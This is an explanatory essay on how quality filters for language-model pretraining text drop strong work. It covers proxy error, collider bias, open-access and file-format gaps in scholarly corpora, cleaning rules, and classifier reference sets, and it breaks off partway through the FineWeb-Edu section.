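# Selection Bias When Language Model Training Text Is Filtered for Quality

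## How a quality filter can keep weak work and drop strong work

Pretraining is the first and by far the most expensive stage in building a large language model. Software feeds the model an enormous amount of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Most of what the finished model can reproduce about medicine, history or philosophy comes from this text.

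The text comes mainly from the web. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) reports that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held around 250 billion pages by late 2023 and was growing by three to five billion a month. Developers train on only a small part of it. They call all the text they collect the candidate pool, and they use quality filters, which are rules and models, to choose which documents to keep. The text that the model trains on is the training corpus.

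Nobody can read billions of documents, so filters rely on signals that software can measure. These signals track quality only loosely, so filters keep some weak work and drop some strong work. In a corpus meant to represent the best writing in a field, wrongly dropped papers are harder to notice than wrongly kept ones because they aren't there to be seen.

### Why developers filter, and in what order

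Developers filter training text to reduce computation and because the resulting models are often better. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each on differently filtered text. Removing low-quality documents improved performance on the tasks they tested, even though it left less text to train on. It also made the models produce more toxic text.

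The benefit of filtering depends on how much computation is available for training. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. They trained models of several sizes on each version, with as many passes over the text as proved useful. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse when trained on the raw sample than on most of the filtered versions. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the raw sample than on any filtered version. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens would overtake a rule-filtered version at about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. Filtering therefore seems to be a way to make good use of limited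 computation rather than a permanent requirement for training language models, and it loses some strong work in the process.

Developers usually collect pages, extract the text, apply simple rules, score what remains, cut the low scorers and weight the rest, in that order. The Allen Institute for AI published the document counts for its open model in *Olmo 3* (2025). Its developers began with 252.6 billion web documents, already stripped of page code. Rules then removed spam sites, very short and very long pages, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A quality classifier, a model trained to score each document's quality, ranked these within each of 24 topics.

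When cutting and weighting the data, the developers set how often documents in each score band would appear. In one example curve from *Olmo 3*, the bottom 40% of documents are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times each. The final mix contained 3.15 billion of the web documents, about 1.2% of the starting number. Repetition makes scoring errors matter more, because a weak document scored in the top band would appear seven times under that curve.

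Much of the missing 99% is duplicate or non-English text, so it should not all be counted as good writing that was rejected. In the sample that Mohri and colleagues used, the English-language filter alone left 28.2% of the tokens. The full set of rules left 13%. Deduplication and a quality classifier then reduced that to 2.1%, and of these steps, only the classifier selects for quality in the ordinary sense.

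Albalak and colleagues divide a quality filter into two parts. A utility function gives each document a score, and a selection mechanism uses the score to decide whether to keep the document. A cut-off mechanism removes documents that score below a threshold, which developers often state as the share of the pool they keep. Two teams can use the same utility function and still build very different corpora if they choose different selection mechanisms or thresholds.

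### Merit, proxies and two kinds of error

A work's merit is how sound and valuable competent readers who have studied it judge it to be. Its visibility is how widely it is cited, linked and copied, and how freely it can be read, whatever its merit. A careful monograph that three people have read has merit but almost no visibility, while a famous paper with a broken argument is highly visible but has little merit.

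A proxy is a measurable signal that stands in for merit, such as a citation count or a classifier's score. A typical classifier learns to tell ordinary pages from a reference set of good text supplied by developers, so its score measures resemblance to that set, not merit itself. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) tested these scores and concluded that they capture something closer to similarity of style or subject. The filters improved models mainly by removing bad text.

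A false accept is weak work that the filter keeps, and a false reject is strong work that it drops. Recall is the share of the strong work in the pool that the filter keeps. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, can be high even when recall is zero. If 100 of 1,000 papers are strong, a filter that rejects everything is right about the other 900, so its accuracy is 90%. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) reports a similar result from work on an Arabic model. On one set of web text, two of the three quality classifiers had high accuracy but an F1 score of 0. F1 combines recall with the share of accepted documents that are good, and it is zero when a classifier correctly identifies no good documents.

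### How much strong work an imperfect proxy loses

Suppose that merit and the proxy both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and that they are jointly normal with correlation *r*. On a scale where each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the proxy score of a paper is then

proxy = *r* × merit + √(1 − *r*²) × noise,

where the noise is also normal and has nothing to do with merit. A filter that keeps the top 10% by proxy sets its threshold at 1.28.

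A paper two standard deviations above average in merit is in the best 2 or 3% of the pool. If merit and the proxy score have a correlation of 0.3, the paper's expected score is only 0.6, less than half the threshold, and noise lifts it over the threshold about 24% of the time. A paper of exactly average merit gets in about 9% of the time, but there are so many middling papers that they fill most of the corpus. The filter keeps about 22% of the top tenth of papers by merit. At a correlation of 0.6, it keeps about 39% of them.

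The calculation is old. Taylor and Russell (1939), in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*, worked it out to counter what they saw as unwarranted pessimism about employment tests that correlate only modestly with performance. Their tables give the share of satisfactory people among those hired. When the strong share of the pool equals the share kept, as in the 10% example, that figure is also the recall, and their entries of .22 and .39 match the results above. For other thresholds the two numbers come apart:

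| Share of pool kept | Recall of the top tenth, *r* = 0.3 | Recall of the top tenth, *r* = 0.6 | Share of corpus from the top tenth, *r* = 0.3 | Share of corpus from the top tenth, *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 24% | 25% | 48% |
| 10% | 22% | 39% | 22% | 39% |
| 20% | 37% | 60% | 19% | 30% |
| 50% | 71% | 90% | 14% | 18% |

A stricter threshold raises the average quality of the corpus but discards more of the best work. No threshold avoids this tradeoff while the proxy for quality stays the same.

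Taylor and Russell were rightly optimistic about how useful weak tests could be to employers. In their main example, half the applicants are satisfactory, the test correlates 0.5 with performance, and the firm hires the top 30%. Of those hired, 74% turn out well, compared with 50% with no test. But this means the firm also rejects about 56% of the satisfactory applicants. An employer with enough good staff can ignore this loss, but someone building a corpus to represent a field's best work can't, because the rejected applicants correspond to the strong papers missing from the corpus.

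This model assumes that merit is normally distributed, which nobody knows to be true, and the actual correlation between score and merit has to be measured for each filter. Still, the arithmetic shows that a filter can lose much of the strongest work without being biased or broken. In this model, a proxy with a respectable correlation of 0.6 and unbiased random error still drops three-fifths of the top tenth.

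### When selection makes merit and visibility look opposed

A second effect can appear even when a filter keeps all the strong work. For example, a pool of 1,000 papers might contain 250 in each combination of strong or weak and visible or obscure. Merit and visibility are unrelated in this pool, since half the visible papers and half the obscure ones are strong. A filter might then drop only the papers that are both weak and obscure.

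The corpus has 750 papers. All 250 obscure papers in it are strong, but only 250 of the 500 visible ones are. The correlation between merit and visibility was 0 in the pool and is −0.5 in the corpus, because obscure papers had to be strong to pass the filter and visible papers did not.

Filtering can make strength and visibility negatively correlated among the papers that remain, even when they are positively correlated in the full pool. For example, a pool of 1,000 papers might contain 350 that are strong and visible, 350 that are weak and obscure, 150 that are strong and obscure, and 150 that are weak and visible. The correlation between strength and visibility in this pool is 0.4. If a filter removes the weak and obscure papers, the correlation among the remaining 650 is −0.3.

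Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox or collider bias, and it also arises when selection depends on a total score. Richard McElreath illustrated it with grant review in a 2020 textbook. If reviewers care about both newsworthiness and trustworthiness, selection alone can make the most newsworthy studies the least trustworthy. In an online reworking of that chapter, *The Haunted DAG & The Causal Terror*, 200 simulated proposals receive independent random scores on the two traits, and the 20 with the highest totals are funded. Among those 20, the correlation between the two scores is −0.77. With a very large number of proposals, it would be near −0.71. The first effect also occurs here, because the total correlates only about 0.71 with trustworthiness. By Taylor and Russell's tables, more than half of the most trustworthy tenth of proposals therefore go unfunded.

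The paradox arises only when a filter responds to both traits. A filter that looked at visibility alone would keep the 500 visible papers, half of them strong, and lose every strong obscure paper. Real filters probably mix the two. The practical danger is checking a proxy against the corpus it helped select. Someone who saw only the 750 surviving papers could conclude that visible papers tend to be weaker, when visibility and merit are unrelated in the pool. Researchers make a similar mistake with large health studies. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) argues that selective participation can substantially distort the associations a study finds, and notes that it is commonly assumed to have little effect. To learn how a proxy relates to merit, researchers have to sample the pool, including rejected papers.

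### Random error and bias against a kind of work

Collider bias is one meaning of "selection bias". *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that the older meaning in epidemiology is systematic error in choosing a representative sample. Filtering can introduce this error too, and a single recall figure isn't enough to detect it.

If 800 of 1,000 strong papers are in a conventional style and 200 are in an unusual one, a filter with purely random errors might keep 70% of each group, or 560 and 140. The corpus is then smaller than it should be but has the right proportions. Another filter might keep 85% of the conventional papers and 10% of the unusual ones, or 680 and 20. It also keeps 700 papers, so its recall is the same 70%, but it removes nearly all the strong work in the unusual style.

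Random error and shared bias also need different remedies. Independent random errors partly cancel, so averaging two proxies that each correlate 0.3 with merit gives a combined correlation of about 0.41 and raises recall of the top tenth from 22% to 27%. If both proxies give the same kind of paper scores that are too low, averaging them does not remove that bias.

A standard cleaning rule removes garbled text by dropping pages with a low proportion of alphabetic characters, but it also drops mathematics. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *CuraWeb* that such rules systematically discarded scientific pages containing formulas, however good the pages were. They loosened or removed eight rules and exempted pages classed as mathematics, science or code from this stage. The original rules kept 32.6% of 39.1 billion documents, and the revised set kept 87.3%. The difference can't be read as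 the amount of strong work recovered, because a later classifier stage removed 11 billion of the documents that passed the revised rules. The bias against formulas is still direct evidence that a filter can drop strong work, because the rule measures the proportion of alphabetic characters and ignores whether the mathematics is correct.

Li and colleagues also report that their revised rules keep 90 to 95% of high-quality documents in a sample. A model labeled which documents were high quality, with manual checks, and the figure depends on those labels. Any claim about false rejects depends on how strong work was identified. That judgment has to be made independently of the filter, or else the test only shows that the filter's results are consistent with its own criteria.

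Independent judges of quality disagree with one another. Longpre and colleagues write of their own quality labels that "we do not have ground truth", and point out that even peer review of academic papers has high variance. Random disagreement makes a filter look worse than it is. If a filter correlates 0.6 with merit and a reviewer's verdicts correlate 0.7, with unrelated errors, the filter and the reviewer correlate only 0.42, and the filter's apparent recall of the top tenth is 28% when the true figure is 39%. Shared taste makes a filter look better than it is. If reviewers and filter both favour the style of well-known journals, both will reject a strong paper written in an unfamiliar style, and nobody will count it as a false reject.

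## Which texts can be collected: access, file format, language and cleaning rules

A quality classifier can score only the text that developers have already collected and cleaned. Paywalls, file formats, language rules and crude cleaning rules exclude much of the text before then, and none of them depends on whether the work is sound. Recall doesn't reflect these losses, because a strong paper excluded at this stage is missing from both the numerator and the denominator.

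### From 200 million records to 8 million full texts

Many collections of scholarly text start from S2ORC (Lo, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which the Allen Institute for AI built from the records of Semantic Scholar, its search engine for academic papers. Semantic Scholar collects records from publishers, archives and web crawls, and groups versions of the same paper, such as a preprint and the later journal article. This gave about 200 million papers.

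Lo and colleagues then removed 95.5 million of them. Some 80 million had fewer than 100 characters of abstract and body text, 15.2 million were not mainly in English, and about 0.3 million had no title or no authors. That left 81.1 million. (The removed and remaining papers add up to about 177 million, so the starting count must be loose.)

They describe the papers without text as "generally of lower quality", but the rule checks only for access, meaning whether Semantic Scholar had a publisher's abstract or a PDF. They added the language rule to reduce errors in their PDF software. It ran last and removed about 16% of the papers that had a title, authors and enough text. A paper needed a score of 0.9 for English from a language detector, so a commentary that quotes long passages of Greek could fail.

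Access mattered even more for full text. Semantic Scholar had PDFs for 28.9 million of the remaining papers, but S2ORC includes body text only for open access papers. A paper counted as open if it came from arXiv (preprints, mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science), the ACL Anthology (computational linguistics) or the open part of PubMed Central (biomedicine), or if Unpaywall, a database of free copies, listed it as open. Only 8.1 million papers qualified. For the other PDFs, S2ORC gives only the bibliography, though most papers also have a publisher's abstract.

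Some free papers probably failed this test by mistake. In *The state of OA*, Piwowar and colleagues (2018) tested a prototype of the service behind Unpaywall against a manual check of 500 articles. The prototype recognised 144 (77%) of the 187 that were free to read. The service may have improved by 2019, the year of the data S2ORC used.

The share of papers with full text varies widely by field:

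| Field | Papers in S2ORC | With full text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.9 million | 669,000 | 17% |
| Physics | 4.9 million | 838,000 | 17% |
| Medicine | 12.8 million | 1.8 million | 14% |
| Computer science | 6.0 million | 580,000 | 10% |
| Economics | 2.3 million | 198,000 | 9% |
| Chemistry | 8.7 million | 484,000 | 6% |
| Philosophy | 384,000 | 15,000 | 4% |
| Engineering | 6.3 million | 228,000 | 4% |
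| History | 690,000 | 22,000 | 3% |

S2ORC lists nearly six times as many mathematics papers as history papers, but among papers with full text the ratio is 30 to one. Training on the full texts would therefore include far less history than the catalogue suggests, even without any judgement of quality.

Catalogues can also omit foreign work before any language rule applies. *Beyond openness* (2025) compares OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, with Wanfang, a large Chinese database, and reports that OpenAlex covered 31 of Wanfang's 44 biology journals but only 7 of its 37 in philosophy and religion. A developer who relied on OpenAlex to list existing work would not know that the other 30 philosophy and religion journals were missing.

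### Open access by field, year and country

Piwowar and colleagues also measured open access in a random sample of 100,000 articles from 2009 to 2015 and found that 36% were free to read. The share was 87% in astronomy and astrophysics and 84% in tropical medicine, but 9% in chemical engineering and 7% in pharmacy. They gave no overall figures for the arts and humanities, which their index covers poorly. *Discipline-specific open access publishing practices and barriers to change* compares these results with a survey by Larivière and Sugimoto, who found a higher overall share, 66%, but a similar ranking of fields. Biomedical research ranked highest in both, and chemistry and engineering ranked lowest.

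These shares limit how many strong papers any later filter can keep. Suppose that open papers in a field are as good on average as closed ones, and that a classifier keeps 70% of the strong papers it sees. A corpus built from open text would hold about 61% of the strong astronomy papers from those years and about 5% of the strong pharmacy papers. Even a perfect classifier would raise the pharmacy figure to only 7%.

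Open and closed papers may differ in quality, but the available evidence doesn't show which are better. Piwowar and colleagues found that open papers received 18% more citations than expected for their field and year, while closed papers received 10% fewer. But citations measure visibility, and papers may attract more of them because they are free to read. By contrast, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the AI Scientist* that a system limited to open papers may miss field-defining work, because leading journals still rely mostly on subscriptions and open publication in the Nature and Cell journals costs authors €9,500 to €11,390. They also cite a test by Lau and Golder in which AI search tools limited to open papers found 39.5% of the relevant studies, against 94.5% for a conventional search. Some of that gap may come from weaknesses in the tools rather than from limited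 access.

Newer figures are higher and differ less between fields. *Snapshot 2024* (Herb, 2025) used OpenAlex to count articles, reviews, books and chapters from 2024. The open share was 52% in the life sciences, 49% in the health sciences, 41% in the social sciences and 38% in the physical sciences. The overall rate is higher in France, where Ouvrir la Science's *Publication of the 2024 French Open Science Monitor* reports that 80% of mathematics publications and 52% of social science publications from 2023 were open. According to STM's *Open Access Uptake by Discipline*, a dashboard from a publishers' trade association, in 2025 the social sciences and humanities caught up with science and medicine in the share of articles that journals made open immediately. Publishers offered this for about 84% of articles in both groups, and authors accepted the offer slightly more than half the time.

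Broad categories can still hide large gaps between specialties. Herb's physical sciences category includes both astronomy and chemical engineering, which were 78 percentage points apart in the older survey. The newer figures therefore don't show whether access has improved in the most closed specialties.

Older work remains mostly closed. In *The machine use of human beings*, Hook (2026) examined 124 million journal articles published since 1945. Hook counts an article as closed if it is free on the publisher's site but has no licence, because the publisher can withdraw it. By that standard, 61% of articles from 2025 are open, compared with 30% of all articles since 1945. A corpus built from open text therefore overrepresents recent work, which is a serious loss in a field where a paper from 1975 may still be the best on its subject.

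Access also varies with where authors work. *Open-Access Publishing in a Global Context* (2025), from the US government statistics agency NCSES, reports that 69% of science and engineering articles by authors in India were closed-access in 2022, compared with 48% for the United States and 29% for the European Union and the United Kingdom combined. A paper from India would thus be much less likely to enter the pool than an equally good one from the EU or UK.

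A paper can be free to read without being free to train on. Hook reports that 47% of open articles from 2025 have the CC BY licence, which allows commercial reuse with credit. About a third of open articles have licences that forbid commercial use or adapted versions, and 11% of open articles from 2025 have no recorded licence. Whether these terms rule out model training is partly a legal dispute, but a cautious developer will exclude much of this text.

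### The papers in a recent open model

*K2-V2* describes a model with 70 billion parameters from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Its developers published unusually detailed counts of their training text. The scholarly papers come from four places, including PhilPapers, an archive and index of philosophy. The word counts and average lengths in *K2-V2* (2025) imply roughly these numbers of documents:

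| Source | Words | Approximate documents |
|---|---|---|
| S2ORC full text | 55.4 billion | 7.3 million |
| PubMed Central full text | 24 billion | 4.6 million |
| S2ORC abstracts | 11.3 billion | 68 million |
| arXiv | 11.1 billion | 1.8 million |
| PubMed abstracts | 4.7 billion | 23 million |
| PhilPapers | 0.5 billion | 46,000 |

S2ORC supplies more than half of the words from papers, so its access rules also affect this corpus. PhilPapers supplies about 0.5%, although some philosophy also comes in through S2ORC. Papers make up only 4.4% of the training mix, while web pages make up about 57% and questions and answers that a model generated from web pages make up another 16%. Most of what a model trained on this mix learns about a field may therefore come from pages that discuss the research rather than from the research itself.

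The developers kept an S2ORC paper only if it had a title and an abstract and was mostly in English. Older humanities articles often have no abstract, so this rule probably removed some of them. The developers filtered the PhilPapers texts by line length and by how much of the text consists of letters, which could exclude some papers in formal logic.

The Allen Institute later stopped relying on S2ORC's descendants and crawled the web for academic PDFs itself. For *Olmo 3*, it collected 238 million unique PDFs, starting mainly from academic sites and paper repositories. The crawler didn't bypass paywalls, and it obeyed robots.txt, a file in which site owners list the pages crawlers should not visit. When a publisher blocks crawlers, even its open papers are missing from such a collection unless another site has a copy.

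A developer can also buy access. Hook notes that anyone who wants closed articles for a language model must license them from publishers, and Weidener and colleagues describe the price of automated access as prohibitive. A licence narrows the gap only for the developer who pays for it, so two models could be trained on very different selections of research from the same field.

### PDFs, scans and books

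Free papers can still be hard to use. A PDF records where characters sit on a page, so software has to work out which of them form a paragraph, a footnote or an equation. *SciLaD* (2025), a paper on another large scholarly dataset, calls the variety of formats the biggest challenge in extracting structured text. Its developers used Grobid, a program that runs on ordinary hardware, because models that read page images would have cost too much at that scale. They cite a comparison in which models trained on Grobid's text performed about as well as models trained on text from olmOCR, a newer image-reading model. This average could hide worse results on pages with complex layouts.

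S2ORC also used Grobid, and two of S2ORC's processing rules affect some kinds of scholarship more than others. Lo and colleagues removed equations and table contents from the body text, though they added a second version with the formulas intact for 1.5 million arXiv papers. They also discarded all 2.27 million PDFs longer than 50 pages because these were more likely to be dissertations or reports, a rule that also excludes papers and monographs of that length.

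*Olmo 3* used olmOCR and dropped any document in which the model failed on more than one page in 250, so a single failed page was enough to exclude a document shorter than 250 pages. After this and further steps, including removing duplicates and documents with personal information, 108 million of the 238 million PDFs remained. Faded scans, unusual typefaces and handwritten notes seem the most likely causes of failure, so the rule probably removes more old work than new.

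Scanning can add texts that the web lacks. The developers of a Slovene model obtained old newspapers, books and journals from the national library, mostly as scans. According to *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026), one model turned the pages into text and a second cleaned it up. The developers also processed recent university theses and two Slovene journals of mathematics and physics. This kind of project needs a cooperative library and can add whole decades of a national literature.

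Book collections from the open web are much less balanced. *MegaScience* (2025) describes 12,800 academic books that its developers found online as PDFs, after removing restricted titles and anything below university level. The books cover seven subjects, none of them in the humanities. Computer science and artificial intelligence account for 6,057 books and economics for 158. K2-V2's main book collection consists of public-domain works and ends in 1919. In a discipline where scholars publish their most important arguments as monographs, a corpus built from these sources would include the journal articles but miss many of the books those articles discuss.

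### How closed work enters second-hand

Models can learn something about a closed paper from open papers that describe it. In what Hook calls "human mining", a researcher with a subscription reads an article, then cites it in an open paper and summarises enough of it for the citation to make sense. To estimate how much models could learn this way, Hook assumes that each article has one result and that one open citation is enough to convey it. Both assumptions are generous, so the estimates are upper limits.

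In Hook's data, 44% of closed articles are cited by at least one open article, 14% are cited only by other closed articles, and 41% are not cited. Among closed articles with an open citation, the median time to the first one fell from 13 years for articles published in 1990 to one year for those published in 2020. Hook attributes the drop to the growth of open publishing, since researchers' citing habits have changed little.

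The content of a closed paper can enter the corpus second-hand only through work that cites it, so collection adds its own bias against overlooked work. If nobody has cited the paper, the corpus can include at most its abstract and catalogue entry, however good the paper is. Many of the uncited 41% may be weak, but the corpus also misses the full text of any strong papers among them.

Hook also followed one paper to see how much of its content could be recovered from the papers citing it. In 2000, Smith and colleagues reported the first composite material whose responses to electric and magnetic fields were both negative. By the end of 2025, 2,066 open articles had cited it. From the earliest of these, a reader could learn what the team built and demonstrated, and that others disputed the interpretation, but not the frequency band, the exact geometry or anything in the figures. Two papers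 from 2005 credited Smith and colleagues with demonstrating negative refraction, which a separate paper reported a year after theirs, and a third attributed the result to different authors. Later citations often mention the paper only as one of a group.

That example is a single famous physics paper, and Hook doesn't break down the larger figures by field. Still, the losses would probably be worse for works valued mainly for their reasoning, because a citing sentence can report a measured value fairly well but can rarely reproduce a twenty-page argument. Hook also notes that the method, caveats and failed approaches often stay behind the paywall.

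In *Project Alexandria*, Schuhmann, Rabby and colleagues (2025) propose restating closed papers without their original wording. They use a language model to turn each paragraph into a structured list of entities, attributes and relationships. They argue that German and US copyright law permits this because copyright protects expression, not facts. To test the method, they had a model write multiple-choice questions about papers in biology, physics, mathematics and computer science. Models given only the lists retained about 95% of the factual knowledge the questions measured.

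The test covers facts that fit a multiple-choice question, so it is weak evidence of whether arguments survive the conversion. The conversion also preserves weak claims as faithfully as strong ones. The sample text in *Project Alexandria* comes from a paper proposing that a "dark matter field fluid" explains the Moon's orbit better than tidal friction does. The resulting list simply records agreement with that model as an attribute of the Earth-Moon system. It keeps a short note on context, but readers can no longer examine the reasoning behind the claim.

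### What the cleaning rules remove

Developers run cleaning rules on whatever they have collected, and web pages get the heaviest treatment. Mohri and colleagues applied three common rules separately to their sample of Common Crawl. They also applied a full set modelled on RefinedWeb, an earlier web dataset, which includes all three and others like them:

| Rule | What it requires | Tokens left |
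|---|---|---|
| English | A language classifier scores the document above a threshold | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Repeated lines, paragraphs and phrases stay below set limits | 45.3% |
| Stop words | At least two occurrences of "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" or "with" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb rules together | All of the above and similar tests | 13% |

The rules remove much of the same text. If the first three worked independently, they alone would leave about 6% of the tokens, but the full set leaves 13%. These figures don't measure how much high-quality text the rules removed.

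The English rule removes scholarship in other languages by design. It can also remove work that mixes languages, such as a bilingual edition or a study of Latin inscriptions, because the classifier gives one score to the whole document.

Repetition rules can remove verse and drama. Six of a villanelle's 19 lines repeat earlier ones, so a 30% limit on repeated lines would remove a page containing only a villanelle. A play or philosophical dialogue that puts speakers' names on separate lines could exceed the limit by more, since up to half of its lines might be names. Mohri and colleagues' results also give little support to using a repetition rule alone, because at every level of computation, at least two of the other datasets produced a better model than the repetition-filtered one.

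Almost any paragraph of English prose passes the stop-word rule, but a page of formulas, a table of results or a very short poem may fail it.

Rules that limit symbols disfavor mathematics more directly. The developers of K2-V2 drop documents with too many characters that are neither letters nor digits, and Lo and colleagues removed paragraphs with too many symbols before training a model on S2ORC. Such rules could remove phonetic transcription and formal logic as well as equations. K2-V2's developers also drop documents whose words are very rare on average, which could exclude texts in medieval spelling or with many transliterated terms.

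Some pipelines use a list of blocked words, usually obscenities, and discard any page that contains one. This rule can remove a medical article on sexual health, a court ruling that quotes an insult, or an essay on a modernist novel.

The evidence is strongest for scientific pages with formulas, whose loss the CuraWeb team documented in a working pipeline. The risks to verse, dialogue and mixed-language scholarship are inferred from how the rules work, without a count of the good pages lost. Developers have also done more to repair the damage to mathematics. K2-V2 includes a separate collection of mathematical web pages, about 279 billion tokens, extracted with software designed to preserve equations. It has no comparable collection for literary or historical scholarship.

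## Building a quality classifier and setting its threshold

The reference set of good text and the threshold mostly determine which of the cleaned documents a quality classifier keeps. Developers tend to choose both by training small models on differently filtered text and comparing them on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Losing one strong but little-known paper doesn't visibly change a benchmark average, so developers can't detect the loss this way.

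### From a reference set to a score

Nait Saada and colleagues described the standard procedure and ran it on RedPajama-V2, a public web dataset of 32 trillion tokens. They tried several reference sets, from 2,250 school science questions to 6.3 million documents of mathematical web text. They converted each document into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers arranged so that similar texts get similar lists. They then took equal numbers of documents from the reference set and the pool and fitted a logistic regression, which finds the weighted sum of the 384 numbers that best separates the two groups. The regression gives any document a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the chance that it came from the reference set. They scored a sample of the pool to see how the scores were distributed, and kept the top *k* percent.

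No one marks documents in the pool as good or bad. Every pool document in the training sample serves as a negative example, including any strong papers.

Many developers replace the embeddings with fastText, a program that classifies text by its words and short runs of words and is fast enough for billions of pages. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a project separate from CuraWeb, compared seven ways of filtering the same web text. The researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on each result and scored it on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. A fastText classifier came first with 30.2. Asking a language model whether each document was helpful gave 28.6, a classifier built on embeddings gave 27.2, and the text with no such filter gave 27.5. The fastText classifier learned from about 400,000 documents, half of them from the reference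 set. It uses single words and adjacent pairs, so it can pick up vocabulary and phrasing but cannot follow an argument across a page.

One of the seven filters selected pages directly by visibility. It kept the top 20% by PageRank, a measure of how likely a reader following links is to arrive at a page. This filter scored 26.1, slightly worse than using no filter.

A classifier's accuracy at telling the reference set from the pool is a poor guide to its value as a filter. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to separate benchmark questions from web pages, which it did with 99.5% accuracy. Exam questions look so unlike web pages that superficial features are probably enough to tell them apart. For a harder task, they ranked 10 million pool documents by similarity to the benchmark questions and trained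 a second classifier to recognise the top tenth, which it did with 75.6% accuracy. Models trained on the second classifier's selection averaged 62.3% on ten benchmarks, against 59.7% for the first.

### The reference sets of GPT-3 and DataComp-LM

For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the reference set combined Wikipedia, a collection of books from the web, and WebText. *The FineWeb Datasets*, by Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), describes WebText as the pages outside Wikipedia that people had linked to in Reddit posts with at least three points from other users. The classifier's standard of quality therefore depended partly on which pages Reddit users had shared and liked. An obscure page could still score well if it resembled text in the reference set.

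GPT-3's developers also randomized the threshold, so as to keep mostly high-scoring documents while letting in some that looked unlike the reference set. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), they drew a random number for each document from a Pareto distribution, which produces mostly small values and a few large ones, and kept the document if the number exceeded 1 minus its score. With α = 9, the setting they used, the chance of keeping a document with score *s* is (2 − *s*)<sup>−9</sup>, which is 64% for a score of 0.95, 10% for 0.71 and only 0.2% for 0.

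The share of documents kept also depends on how the classifier's scores are distributed. *The Pile* (2021), which describes an open dataset, applied the same method with its own classifier and reports that α = 9 would keep 6% of documents. Its developers needed more text, so they chose α = 3, which kept 24%.

Li and colleagues compared a reference set like GPT-3's with a less obvious one. Half of the second set came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of mostly machine-written questions and answers for training chatbots. The other half was high-scoring posts from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of difficult topics. The table shows their results for models with about 7 billion parameters. Its last column gives average accuracy from a similar comparison by Mizrahi and colleagues, who used their own ranking method and different benchmarks, so only figures in the same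 column are comparable.

| Reference set | Score, Li and colleagues | Accuracy, Mizrahi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 41.0 | 60.2% |
| Approximation of GPT-3's mix | 37.5 | – |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 55.9% |
| OpenWebText2, a public imitation of WebText | 34.7 | – |
| arXiv papers | – | 52.6% |
| No classifier | 36.9 | 56.0% |

(The 36.9 is for the published RefinedWeb dataset, which is close to the pool that Li and colleagues filtered but not identical.)

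Selecting text that resembles arXiv papers, the most obvious reference set for a research corpus, gave a worse model than not selecting at all. But the ten benchmarks mostly test general knowledge, school science, common sense and passage completion. They are a reasonable guide for someone building a general assistant, but a poor measure of how well a corpus covers a research field. Li and colleagues got a similar result. Their score fell by 1.6 points when they replaced a third of their filtered web text with Wikipedia, books, arXiv papers, code and Stack Exchange answers.

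Some of the advantage of the winning reference sets may come from their similarity to the tests. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a set of French and English models, describes an experiment that hid benchmark questions in a large web corpus and compared how different classifiers ranked them. The classifiers from DataComp-LM and FineWeb-Edu ranked them near the top. The Gaperon classifier, trained on ratings of general qualities such as accuracy, clarity and depth, did not noticeably favour them. However, leaked questions don't seem to explain the DataComp-LM results. When Li and colleagues removed text that overlapped with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and retrained the model, its MMLU score rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7%.

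Benchmark scores also don't determine which documents a filter should keep. Mizrahi and colleagues compared the DataComp-LM classifier with their own version, which targeted 39 varied benchmarks. Models trained on the two selections performed almost equally well on both the ten standard benchmarks and the other 39. Yet the two filters' top tenths had only 32% of their documents in common. A strong paper could therefore be in one corpus and missing from the other, and the benchmark scores would give a developer no reason to prefer either corpus.

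### How FineWeb-Edu's rating prompt treats research writing

FineWeb-Edu replaces the fixed reference set with ratings from a language model. Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 70B rate the educational value of 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5. They used 410,000 of the ratings to train a small model that predicts the rating from a page's embedding, and the rest to check it. They then ran the small model over FineWeb, a cleaned web dataset of 15 trillion tokens, rounded each prediction to a whole number and kept pages with 3 or more. That left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb.

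In the check, the small model reached an F1 score of 82% at identifying pages rated 3 or higher. This score measures agreement with Llama's ratings, which the team treated as correct, so it can't reveal errors in those ratings.

The team told Llama to concentrate on what children learn in primary and middle school because they did not want it to favour "highly technical pages like arXiv abstracts and submissions". The prompt awards points one at a time. The third point goes to text that introduces concepts relevant to school curricula, even if it includes ideas too complex for young pupils. The fourth requires material at a level "not higher than grade school". The fifth is for text that is easy to follow and "devoid of any non-educational or complex content".

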